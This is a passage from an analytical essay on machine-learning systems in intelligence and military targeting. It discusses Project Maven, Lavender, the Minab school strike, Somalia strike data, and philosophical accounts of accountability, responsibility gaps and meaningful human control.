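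Intelligence assessments lost their caveats long before machine-learning fusion systems existed. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) cites Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on Iraq's weapons, which found that several key judgements did not properly reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them. Machine-learning models add further caveats, such as those about error rates and training data, and people who receive the assessment later are often less able to tell which of these matter.

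### How British officials treated AI-based intelligence

Hughes and colleagues wrote their study at the Alan Turing Institute for GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces all-source assessments for British ministers and senior officials. Between June 2023 and January 2024 they held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise, a structured discussion of an imagined crisis, with 16 senior officials from across government. The crisis concerned election security, and the evidence included outputs from a fictitious but technically plausible classification system.

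The officials questioned the AI-based evidence much harder than they normally question other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify that something had happened than to establish why. They also trusted its outputs more when these agreed with sources that people could interpret. They thought an AI output could justify further investigation but not, on its own, high-stakes action.

Both preferences seem reasonable. Whether an event took place is usually a puzzle, while its cause is often closer to a mystery. Corroboration is also good protection if the second source is independent, so a briefing that mentions corroboration also has to mention any origin the sources share.

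The exercise is limited evidence of how officials would behave in a real crisis. Only 16 officials took part, and Hughes and colleagues warn that people may act differently when they know researchers are watching. Because the outputs were fictitious, the exercise could show what made officials comfortable, but not whether they relied on the right outputs.

It did show that a caveat can reach officials and still have no effect. The officials' technical knowledge varied widely, and those who knew the most led the conversation, which shut the others out of parts of it. One participant, who admitted to knowing very little about AI, said "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". Analysts are used to writing for readers who need no technical skill, and one interviewee thought that a report had "gone wrong" if it required any. That is a good rule for prose, but it is hard to follow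 when the main weakness of a judgement is statistical. Hughes and colleagues cite evidence given to the Covid-19 public inquiry that Boris Johnson struggled with the statistics his scientific advisers showed him during the pandemic.

Hughes and colleagues want analysts to simplify the technical caveats in stages, a process they call dimensionality reduction. An analyst would start with several measures of a model, such as its error rates and the origin of its training data. She would reduce these to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then to a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would influence the probability term and the statement of analytic confidence in the finished assessment.

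A model's error rates have to be condensed into a rating, because no minister will read a table of them before every decision. But two models can get the same middling rating for different reasons. One might have been very accurate on last year's cases and erratic since, while the other is mediocre but steady. The first needs a new test before anyone relies on it, and the second's assessments need corroboration from another source. A single rating hides this difference unless it comes with a short reason, such as "less reliable since March".

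The participants generally agreed that most finished products need only say that AI played a part, since the analyst remains responsible for weighing its limits. Sometimes they would not mention it at all, for example when software only helped to check a source. One worry was that a detailed description of a tool might lead officials to give it more weight than other sources. But the officials in the exercise asked hard questions because they knew that AI was involved, and officials who don't know can't ask them. A sensible rule is to tell officials about the software whenever the judgement would change if the software's contribution were wrong.

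The study ends with six recommendations:

- Common guidance on how to express uncertainty that comes from AI, including when an assessment has to mention it.
- Layered reporting, with a plain assessment on top and technical details for anyone who asks.
- A review of what training analysts need.
- Basic training for decision-makers and their staff.
- Short, optional expert briefings immediately before high-stakes meetings in which AI-based intelligence carries much of the weight.
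- Formal accreditation of systems against minimum requirements for robustness, security, transparency and recorded bias.

Under the accreditation proposal, a central programme would approve a system in general, and each organisation would then approve its use for a specific problem. The second approval matters more, because a model that sorts news reports well may be useless for deciding who is behind a disinformation campaign. The briefings are optional, which is a weakness because officials who don't realise how little they know may decline them.

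### Approval in seconds

Hughes and colleagues left operational and tactical decisions out of their study, and people may be less cautious when making them. The journalist Katrina Manson, whose book *Project Maven* appeared in 2026, describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but later changed his mind. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports that he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up on his screen, with little idea why the software had flagged them. One case can't show how common this behaviour is, but the experiments on automation bias would lead us to expect it.

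Manson also reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 a day afterwards. Processing a target does not mean striking it, and it is unclear from the figures how much work "process" covers. Still, the larger number of targets puts pressure on reviewers. Suppose 100 people each spend eight hours a day checking targets. With 1,000 targets they have 48 minutes for each one, and with 5,000 they have less than ten. Supporters of such systems can fairly say that software saves time that people could spend on checking, provided commanders hold the number of targets steady. If commanders ask for more targets, each one gets less attention than before.

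The American military says that commanders always make the final call. Manson doesn't dispute this, but she argues that the steps before the call now happen so fast that people are losing the ability to verify them.

The best-known claims about very short checks concern Israel's war in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham published them in +972 Magazine and Local Call in November 2023 and April 2024, relying mostly on intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. According to his reports, a system called the Gospel recommended buildings and other structures to attack, while one called Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. Early in the war, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. An internal check of several hundred cases reportedly found it right about 90% of the time, after which officers could treat its output much like an order.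 One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

If 90% of the marks on the whole list were correct, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake. Checking that each target was male would have removed few of them. Suppose that all the real militants on the list were men, and that 80% of the people marked by mistake were also men (the 80% is an invented figure). Passing the check then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and raises the probability that a mark is correct from 0.90 to 0.92.

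The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. According to the military, analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the requirements of international law and Israeli orders. The military says the Gospel helps analysts by producing recommendations that a person must then check.

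The two accounts conflict less about the software than they seem to, since a database that cross-references sources could well produce a ranked list of people. They conflict mainly about how officers used it. The military's statements mainly describe its rules, while Abraham's sources describe what they say happened in practice, so both could be partly accurate. A log of how long each approval took and how many recommendations officers refused would settle much of the disagreement. Without one, the 20-second figure rests on the word of anonymous witnesses who were in a position to know.

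### A vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in north-western Syria. About 300 metres away, two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving a man named Barakat home after all three had finished work at an olive press. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

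Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. The military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

The software apparently detected a real vehicle on the road, which was useful during a raid because a vehicle might carry reinforcements. The detection was not evidence that these men were hostile; somebody drew that conclusion afterwards. The published account leaves open what else the commander had seen and whether he knew that software had spotted the vehicle. It does show that the software directed attention to a car that people would otherwise have overlooked, when they had very little time to find out who was in it.

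### Somalia before and after Maven

Individual cases cannot show whether Maven makes civilian deaths more or less common, so Airwars and The Intercept also compared two periods in Somalia. According to Manson, Maven reached the Baledogle airbase there in December 2017. The investigation compares the two years before that date with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a blog's summary of the article, gives these figures, to which the third row adds a simple division:

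| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Airwars compiles its records from official statements, local and international news, photographs, social media and internal military documents, as The Intercept (2020) explained when the database first appeared. The records therefore include strikes the military has never acknowledged. The count also depends on how closely journalists and researchers were watching, so better reporting in the later period could have raised it by itself.

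Most of the rise in deaths matches the rise in strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the greater number of strikes, and the other 19 to more deaths per strike. The change in the last row could be due to chance. If "1 in 7" means 9 of 64 strikes and "more than 1 in 5" means 31 of 153, a gap at least that large would appear more than a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

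The comparison can't separate Maven's effects from those of policy changes. In 2017, the Trump administration declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before then, American forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. Afterwards the rules were looser, lower-ranking officers could approve strikes, and private contractors did more of the work. The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that targets no longer had to pose a threat to the United States, so commanders could attack anyone they judged to be a member of al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike.

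Maven may also have increased the number of strikes, since it was partly meant to find more targets faster. But the administration changed the rules about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period already includes some strikes under the new rules. A month-by-month count would help separate the two effects. If strikes rose in the spring of 2017 and then levelled off, the rule change is the better explanation, while a second jump in early 2018 would suggest that Maven, or something else that arrived with it, had an effect. Comparing Somalia with a country where the rules changed but Maven was absent would help more.

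A strike on 1 April 2018, four months into the "after" period, killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam, who had accepted a lift in a pickup truck. American personnel had been watching live video of the truck and logging each "adult male" who got in or out, and they mistook the woman and child for a man. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that investigators acknowledged the deaths but found that the unit had followed standard procedures. The deaths count against the later period whether or not an algorithm had processed the video.

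Airwars and The Intercept write that other factors contributed, and that isolating AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. They also find no evidence for advocates' claim that AI reduced harm or made strikes more accurate. That finding is fair, but the same data couldn't have revealed a modest benefit either, since even more people might have died under looser rules without Maven.

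Manson's figures for the early software give some reason for doubt. In unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and at times less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from that country.

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to deterring wars and to protecting civilians when wars happen. The article includes no reply from the Pentagon. US Africa Command, which runs operations in Somalia, takes the general position that protecting civilians is a moral imperative and says it investigates every allegation thoroughly. Its commander, General Michael Langley, said this in May 2025, according to Capital FM's *AFRICOM still ‘very transparent’, Langley says amid casualty disclosure concerns*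 (2025). By then the command had stopped including casualty figures in its announcements of strikes, citing operational security. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions since 2007 have killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while the military has confirmed five.

### The school at Minab

Of the 2026 strikes, the one on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, has the most published detail about AI. On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation anonymously described a series of preventable failures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon has not released its report. Most other coverage repeats a single Bloomberg investigation,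 so it should count as roughly one source.

The failure began in the main American targeting database, which still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and painted play markings. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. The record stayed in that system for nearly seven years, and the people who needed it could not see it.

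NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used a seven-year-old satellite image in which the school did not appear. This doesn't quite fit with the commercial image from 2018, which shows walls and a pitch that should also have been visible in about 2019. The officials' image may have been older than reported, or too poor for anyone to recognise a school.

The software's role is harder to establish. Officials said that some staff at US Central Command relied heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the error. If both accounts are accurate, the staff relied on the software for a check that Palantir had never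 promised. Palantir has since added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify the target. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that the tools have already found some anomalies. This suggests that an automatic check was feasible before the strike, though not that it would have caught this error.

Time and staffing also played a part. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that preparing a proposed target list took minutes with Maven, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess the risk to civilians, and no one from those teams had reviewed the site.

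None of this establishes that software chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the same distinction, and notes that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. However, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the statement that Maven recommended the site. Even if it did, the recommendation may only have repeated the old label. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, but as of 23 October the unpublished inquiry had not resolved AI's role. The Pentagon has said publicly only that the incident remains under investigation.

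A UN fact-finding mission examined the Minab strike and a second strike the same day, at Lamerd, that killed 22 people. It found reasonable grounds to conclude that both were war crimes. The officials' account of AI's role is about the Minab strike, and it has not been established what part, if any, AI played at Lamerd.

Official admissions in older cases don't settle the question either. The military has acknowledged that an earlier air strike killed a student, Abdul Rahman al-Rawi, and has sent condolences to his family, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. Around the time of the strike, an American official spoke about using computer vision to find threats. Neither the admission nor this general remark shows whether software helped select the target.

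### What makes an approval a real check

An approval is a check only if it has a reasonable chance of catching a wrong recommendation. Twenty seconds will rarely be enough, since airport officers in the Facewise experiment took 11 to 13 seconds just to compare two photographs. A person who approves a target needs to look at the latest image and its date, read the reports behind the recommendation, and consider what else the place or person could be. For a building, this will probably take minutes even if nothing is wrong.

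Urgency is often a reason to shorten the check, and sometimes a good one. A vehicle may drive away, and a crew defending a ship against a missile may have only seconds. The crew can't make a meaningful check in that time, so the decision to scrutinize is the commander's earlier one about where the system may fire and at what. At Minab, however, the building had not moved, and the evidence that it was a school had been available for years. The hurry came from the order to hit so many targets at once, so a commander could have avoided it by checking the list earlier or approving fewer targets.

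The approver also needs access to the evidence. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, argues in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* that commanders should be able to see the intelligence behind their strikes and question it directly. She also thinks a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike. At Minab, a recent image with its date might have been enough. The approver also has to be able to see evidence against the recommendation, including notes in other systems like those of the 2019 analysts. If part of the evidence is in a compartment the approver can't enter, someone who can has to check that part and put their name to it.

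Software can do some of this work, for example by holding back any target whose newest image is more than a year old until a person has ordered a new one. Such a rule would block some genuine targets, but it doesn't depend on anyone staying alert overnight.

A reviewer's authority to refuse a target depends partly on what happens if the reviewer does nothing. If a target stays on the list unless someone objects in time, a busy reviewer approves it by doing nothing. Requiring approval to keep a target on the list means that a delay protects anyone in the targeted building. Reviewers also need to be able to refuse without proving that the software is wrong, since "I can't tell what this building is" is a sufficient reason. A commander who sets a daily number of targets takes away some of this authority, regardless of the written rules.

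The last requirement is a record of both refusals and approvals, with the reasons, the time spent and the evidence the reviewer opened. If one recommendation in ten is wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, they should refuse about 50 of every 1,000 recommendations. If they refuse none, either the system is far better than anyone believes or nobody is checking properly. To find out which, an agency can borrow a method from airports, where software inserts pictures of fictitious weapons into the X-ray images that screeners see. The agency could plant 20 faulty targets in the reviewers' queue, such as a depot whose latest image shows a playground, with safeguards that stop these targets from reaching a weapon. A reviewer who accepts 15 of the 20 isn't providing much of a check, and the agency can learn this without waiting for a real error.

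## Who is responsible for an automated assessment

An agency can retrain or replace a reviewer who accepts planted targets. When a real error gets through, deciding who should answer for it is harder, because a software company, several agency offices and a commander have all contributed. The word "responsible" adds to the confusion because people use it to mean several things.

### What accountability means

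*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a parliament, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Bovens requires that the consequences be possible, though they need not happen. They may be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and a different body may impose them. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, for example, but a parliament that reads their findings can put pressure on a minister.

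This definition excludes some things that are often called accountability. An agency that publishes its testing policy is transparent, but it is not accountable for the policy until a particular body can question the agency about it. A commander who gives orders controls his staff, but they are accountable to him only if they have to explain afterwards what they did. In intelligence, the forum also needs access to secrets. A committee can ask why the analyst believed source 17, but it needs his file to judge her answer.

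Four other ideas are easy to confuse with accountability:

- *Causing a harm.* The driver who told his cousin a false story about missiles helped to cause the strike that followed, though he may have done nothing worse than gossip.
- *Being blameworthy.* A person did something wrong and has no good excuse, such as having had no way to know.
- *Being legally liable.* A court can make someone pay or punish them. Some laws make a manufacturer pay for a defective product however careful it was, so liability does not always require blame.
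- *Holding a duty of office.* A job gives someone a task before anything goes wrong. A head of assessment has to check the sourcing of every product, including those that turn out to be right.

An analyst who judged that a warehouse was "likely" to hold missiles should have to explain that judgment if the warehouse was empty. If she handled the evidence well, the explanation should clear her. She is accountable in either case, and the forum questions her to find out whether she is also to blame.

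### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the best-known argument that learned systems can leave nobody to blame. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Nobody has enough control over a learned system, or enough knowledge of it, to meet that condition for a particular output.
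3. So when such an output causes harm, there may be nobody to blame.

The first premise fits the way people treat ordinary machines. According to Matthias, an operating manual describes what the machine will do, and so transfers control and the responsibility that comes with it from the maker to the user. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down his house is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

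Matthias supports the second premise by describing how the programmer's role has changed. Someone who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it. The maker of a neural network cannot read what it has learned, and can only infer it by trying test inputs. If the system keeps learning in use, its behaviour also depends on surroundings that the maker never sees. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The maker could not have predicted this. Matthias argues that a human supervisor would not solve the problem, because the machine is often faster or better informed, and if an expert could check every output, the machine would be unnecessary.

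Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and looks for someone to blame:

- The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have told the buyer that the weapon could choose wrong targets, in which case the buyer accepted the risk. And the more the weapon decides for itself, the more they resemble the parents of a grown-up child.
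- The commander accepted a risk, as he does when he fires artillery that may land off target. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, blaming him for its choice is unfair.
- The machine cannot take the blame either, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow adds the premise that someone must be justly answerable for deaths in war. He argues that respect for an enemy requires at least this much, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and for what reasons. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

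A fusion system does not fire weapons, and Sparrow thought that human approval would avoid his problem in the short to medium term. But he also describes a fighter pilot whose software combines data from radar and other sensors into icons marked as friend or foe. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if he relies on an icon that is wrong, and leaves the question open. A commander who reads "likely" in an assessment is in a similar position, although he usually has more time.

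### Replies to the argument

The first premise is true only if "the relevant facts" need not include the outcome itself. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the result. She could not foresee how the coin would land, but she knew she was leaving the matter to chance. In the same way, people are answerable for choosing to deploy a system whose individual outputs they cannot foresee.

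Probabilities make this reply stronger. If a commander strikes ten warehouses that each have a 0.69 probability of holding missiles, and the cases are independent, the probability that all ten hold missiles is only about 2%. He can be almost certain that at least one strike will be a mistake, though he cannot know which. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote, because a high success rate is no guarantee against the error that actually happened. That is correct, but the person who deploys the system can still learn from the rate what risk she is taking with other people. In another footnote he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point", although it is often the main point for an inquiry into a wrong assessment.

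A drawback of this reply is that it holds people responsible for the risk they took, whatever the result. Two commanders who strike on the same evidence have made the same choice, even if one hits missiles and the other kills night workers. A forum that accepts this should also question some commanders whose strikes succeeded, which few forums do.

The second premise is strongest for systems that learn while they operate. An agency can require its fusion model to stay fixed between releases, so that evaluators test the same version that analysts use. Evaluators cannot foresee every output, but they can find out whether the model counts copied reports twice or treats a broken antenna as evidence. An official who skips such tests cannot use ignorance of these faults as an excuse.

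Several people can also share control. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, rejects Sparrow's conclusion, arguing that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility. This argument works well for the officers in the chain, but less well for the company that built the model or the civilian agency that labelled its data, since neither takes orders from the commander.

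*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that arguments like Sparrow's rest on an incoherent idea. The objection is strongest against the idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions yet cannot be responsible for them. Sparrow would presumably answer with his comparison to child soldiers, who act for themselves but lack the understanding that blame requires. Fusion software leaves less room for this dispute. The gated model that gave 0.91 on both a clear and a cloudy day was computing weights, and nobody needs to settle whether it "decided" anything before asking who chose to rely on it.

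Even if the first two premises were true, the conclusion would be narrower than it sounds, because it concerns only blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, separate four gaps:

- Culpability: nobody meets the conditions for blame.
- Moral accountability: people cannot explain to one another why they acted, for example because a doctor does not understand the software behind her own diagnosis.
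- Public accountability: citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private company does the relevant work.
- Active responsibility: those who design or use a system do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the means to do it.

One gap can exist without the others. An agency may fully explain an error for which nobody was to blame, or punish an analyst without explaining the error. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn against treating better explanation methods as a complete solution. An attribution can show an analyst that the image counted for 0.33, but she may still lack the time or standing to object.

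Sparrow accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault. He objects only to methods of fighting that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. His argument therefore applies to an untested fusion system whose recommendations officers approve in twenty seconds, but not to fusion systems in general.

### Many hands

So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that an outsider cannot tell who contributed what. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. Bovens describes officials who follow inherited practices, add a few of their own and leave before anyone sees the results, so that an organisation's conduct comes from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore think that bureaucracies had gaps in culpability long before machine learning.

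Software increases the number of people who shape an assessment. For example, an engineer fills missing intercepts with an average value, a contractor labels old warehouses, and an official approves the release. Three years later, all of them have other jobs. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an encyclopedia article, notes that people and technical components also affect each other, which makes it even harder to reconstruct what happened. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named three further barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of their programs while refusing liability for them.

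Dividing responsibility among many people can also make errors more likely. Three independent checkers who each catch half of the errors let 12.5% through. If each relaxes because the other two exist, and catches only a tenth, 73% get through, compared with 50% for a single checker who catches half.

Bovens describes four ways a forum can assign responsibility. It can hold the whole organisation to account without sorting out who did what. It can start with the person at the top, who takes the blame in public and then questions subordinates in private. It can hold every member answerable for everything, which is quick but treats a junior statistician the same as the director who ordered the wrongdoing. Or it can judge each person by what they did.

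Judging individuals is the fairest method, and Bovens prefers it on moral grounds when a forum imposes penalties. But it also requires the most evidence. Without the replay records that an audit needs, a forum will tend to blame whoever is easiest to identify.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of a highly automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator may take the blame despite having little control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it.

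Her main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. But the plant's managers had left a troublesome pipe in service for weeks, and workers had cut corners when testing valves to save the managers time and money.

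Elish does not claim that the operators were blameless, since shutting off the pumps made the accident much worse. Her evidence, a few famous accidents and the press coverage of them, shows how blame can be misplaced but not how often this happens.

An intelligence analyst could easily become a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she had little power to prevent. Her name is in the record, while the people who chose the training data are hard to trace. Blanchard and Taddeo report concerns that a model's programmers may know of blind spots that the analyst using it cannot see. If her agency promises that "a human reviews every output" and then gives her 300 outputs a day, the main effect is to assign her the blame in advance for errors she has little time to catch. An inquiry can check for this by comparing what each person could have changed with the share of the blame that person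 received.

Blaming the machine is the opposite mistake, because it excuses everyone, including the analyst and whoever decided that the algorithm was good enough.

### Meaningful human control

Both mistakes suggest that someone should settle how people will control a system before it goes into use. "Meaningful human control" began as a slogan in the debate about autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven turned it into two conditions. Having a person in the loop is not enough to meet them, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on may lack the information or the options to influence what matters.

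The first condition, tracking, requires the whole system, including its operators, to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the facts those reasons depend on. For example, the method would have to show whether children were in a building, and the operation would have to change if they were. A system that works with probabilities can meet this condition, but somebody has to decide how reliable it must be for its purpose.

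In the warehouse case where the intercept only repeats the driver's story, the evidence tracks well whether the building holds missiles, but not whether people are inside. If the building holds missiles, the trucks appear and the driver talks in 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of cases. If it holds none, both happen in 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. But none of the sources depends on whether people are inside, so the output is 0.69 whether the building is empty or a night shift is at work. Under the tracking condition, a strike that relied on this output alone would not be under meaningful human control, however accurate the system was about missiles.

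The second condition, tracing, requires that an outcome can always be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person must be able to understand what the system can do, what its use may lead to, and that others may rightly blame them for those effects. An engineer may know the model's weaknesses without knowing that anyone will use it to choose targets, while a commander may know exactly what his missiles will do but nothing about the model. If nobody can understand both the model and the effects of using it, the condition fails, regardless of how many people formally approved the system.

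An agency could satisfy tracing on paper by giving one official a title and a day of training. The two conditions also do not determine how to divide blame when several people meet them. They are more useful for deciding whether to deploy a system than for judging individuals afterwards.

### An empty warehouse

Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.69 and flags that the intercept and the informant's report probably come from the same source. The analyst writes "likely", with low confidence. The head of assessment issues the product with its caveats intact. The commander reads them and orders a strike that night. The strike hits a warehouse that turns out to hold grain, and kills two workers.

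| Role | Could have known | Could have changed | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model handles copies, broken feeds and unfamiliar cases | The design, the tests, the warnings on the screen | Defects, and known weaknesses it did not disclose |
| Data owner | Where each report came from, and who labelled the training cases | Labels, grades, links between reports with one origin | Accurate provenance and prompt corrections |
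| Accrediting official | The test results, and what nobody had tested | Whether the agency may use the system, and for what | Allowing this use, and letting it continue |
| Analyst | The reports she could open, the warning, other explanations | The wording, the caveats, a request for a new image | Her reasoning from the evidence she could see |
| Head of assessment | The summary of sources, and whether anyone had checked the hidden ones | Whether to issue the product, and how long analysts had for it | The finished product, including anything that editing removed |
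| Commander | The probability, the low confidence, how little he knew about who was inside | Whether to strike, when, and after how much more surveillance | The decision to act on this evidence |

The empty warehouse does not show that the assessment was bad. If the system is calibrated, 31 of every 100 warehouses that it gives a 0.69 probability of holding missiles will hold none. The developer, the data owner and the analyst should each account for their part in the assessment, but on these facts all three may have done their jobs well.

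The commander has more to explain. He knew that the confidence was low and that the evidence amounted to one image and one story. His plan also depended on the missiles still being there and the building being free of civilians. On the earlier figures, these conditions lowered the chance that everything was as he hoped to 0.53. If he could have watched the doors for another day with little risk, he is to blame for not doing so, even though the software gave him a reasonable number. But he may not be to blame if he had good evidence that the missiles would be fired at a city by morning.

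The accrediting official's responsibility is a separate question. If she approved the system only for deciding where to point satellites, somebody later extended its use to strikes. Either she allowed that, she failed to notice, or someone hid it from her. It is seldom obvious who extended a system's use, because each new use looks much like the last.

How much the analyst should answer for depends on the training and authority her agency gave her. According to Kathleen Vogel and colleagues, whom Blanchard and Taddeo cite, analysts who use such tools must be able to make good use of the output, recognise the limits of the data and of how the software handles it, and find other sources that make up for its blind spots. If her agency neither trained her nor let her request a new image, the analyst could do little more than pass on the warning, as she did.

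### A hidden link, a lost warning and an unforeseeable error

A small change in the facts can change who is to blame. The record connecting the informant to the intercepted call might sit in a compartment that neither the analyst nor the software can access. The system would then treat the two reports as independent and give 0.87, and the assessment would say "very likely". If the office that runs the informant knew about the connection and told nobody who could correct the assessment, that office is to blame. If two agencies each held half of the record, so that neither could see the connection, the senior officials who divided the files without giving anyone access to both halves should answer for that arrangement. In either case the analyst has a good excuse, unless the two reports were so alike that she should have asked whether they were connected.

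The commander might say he would have struck at 0.69 anyway. If so, hiding the link did not cause the deaths. It was still a serious failure, and the office should answer for it, because the next commander may be more careful.

If the software displays a warning and the analyst passes it on, but an editor cuts it to save space, the head of assessment answers for the cut. If the warning reaches the commander and he dismisses it, he is responsible. If the analyst dismisses it herself, a forum should ask how many warnings she sees before blaming her. Reading 200 a day at one minute each would take more than three hours. If only two of the 200 usually matter, the developer who set the threshold and the official who approved it share the blame for training her to ignore them.

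Responsibility is hardest to allocate when no test would have found the error. The adversary may have staged the trucks and the rumour by a method nobody had seen before, while everyone involved did careful work. In that case, Matthias's conclusion that nobody is to blame seems right. He gives a similar example that involves no learning system. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a signal delay of 20 minutes, when it falls into a hole. Society blames nobody and bears the loss.

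Even when nobody could have foreseen a particular error, the risk of error may have been foreseeable. If evaluators ran 300 independent, realistic tests and saw no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or ten failures a year at 1,000 uses. The accrediting official knew this, or should have, and has to explain why the benefit justified the risk and who bore it. She may have an excellent answer, but the agency still owes the families an explanation and, in many people's view, redress, even though nobody did wrong. If the adversary uses the same trick six months later, the people who could have acted on the first case can no longer say that it was unforeseeable.

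### Four ways to allocate responsibility

One proposal makes the agency answer for its assessments, regardless of which employee or program introduced an error. An outside forum can then demand an explanation without first working out who contributed to the error. The agency also has a reason to fix its procedures. But an organisation can apologise, pay from public funds and carry on as before. If no individual expects to answer to anyone, the active responsibility gap remains. The agency's secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to see whether anything has changed.

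Making the commander answer for the decision matches how armed forces already work, and it places responsibility with the person who can still stop the strike. Sparrow's objection applies here, because a commander who receives a rating of "very likely" that results from a hidden shared source would be blamed for something he could not see. A narrower rule would make him answer only for what he did with the information he had and whether he asked for more. This avoids most of the unfairness, but it gives him a reason not to ask, since every extra fact makes him answerable for more.

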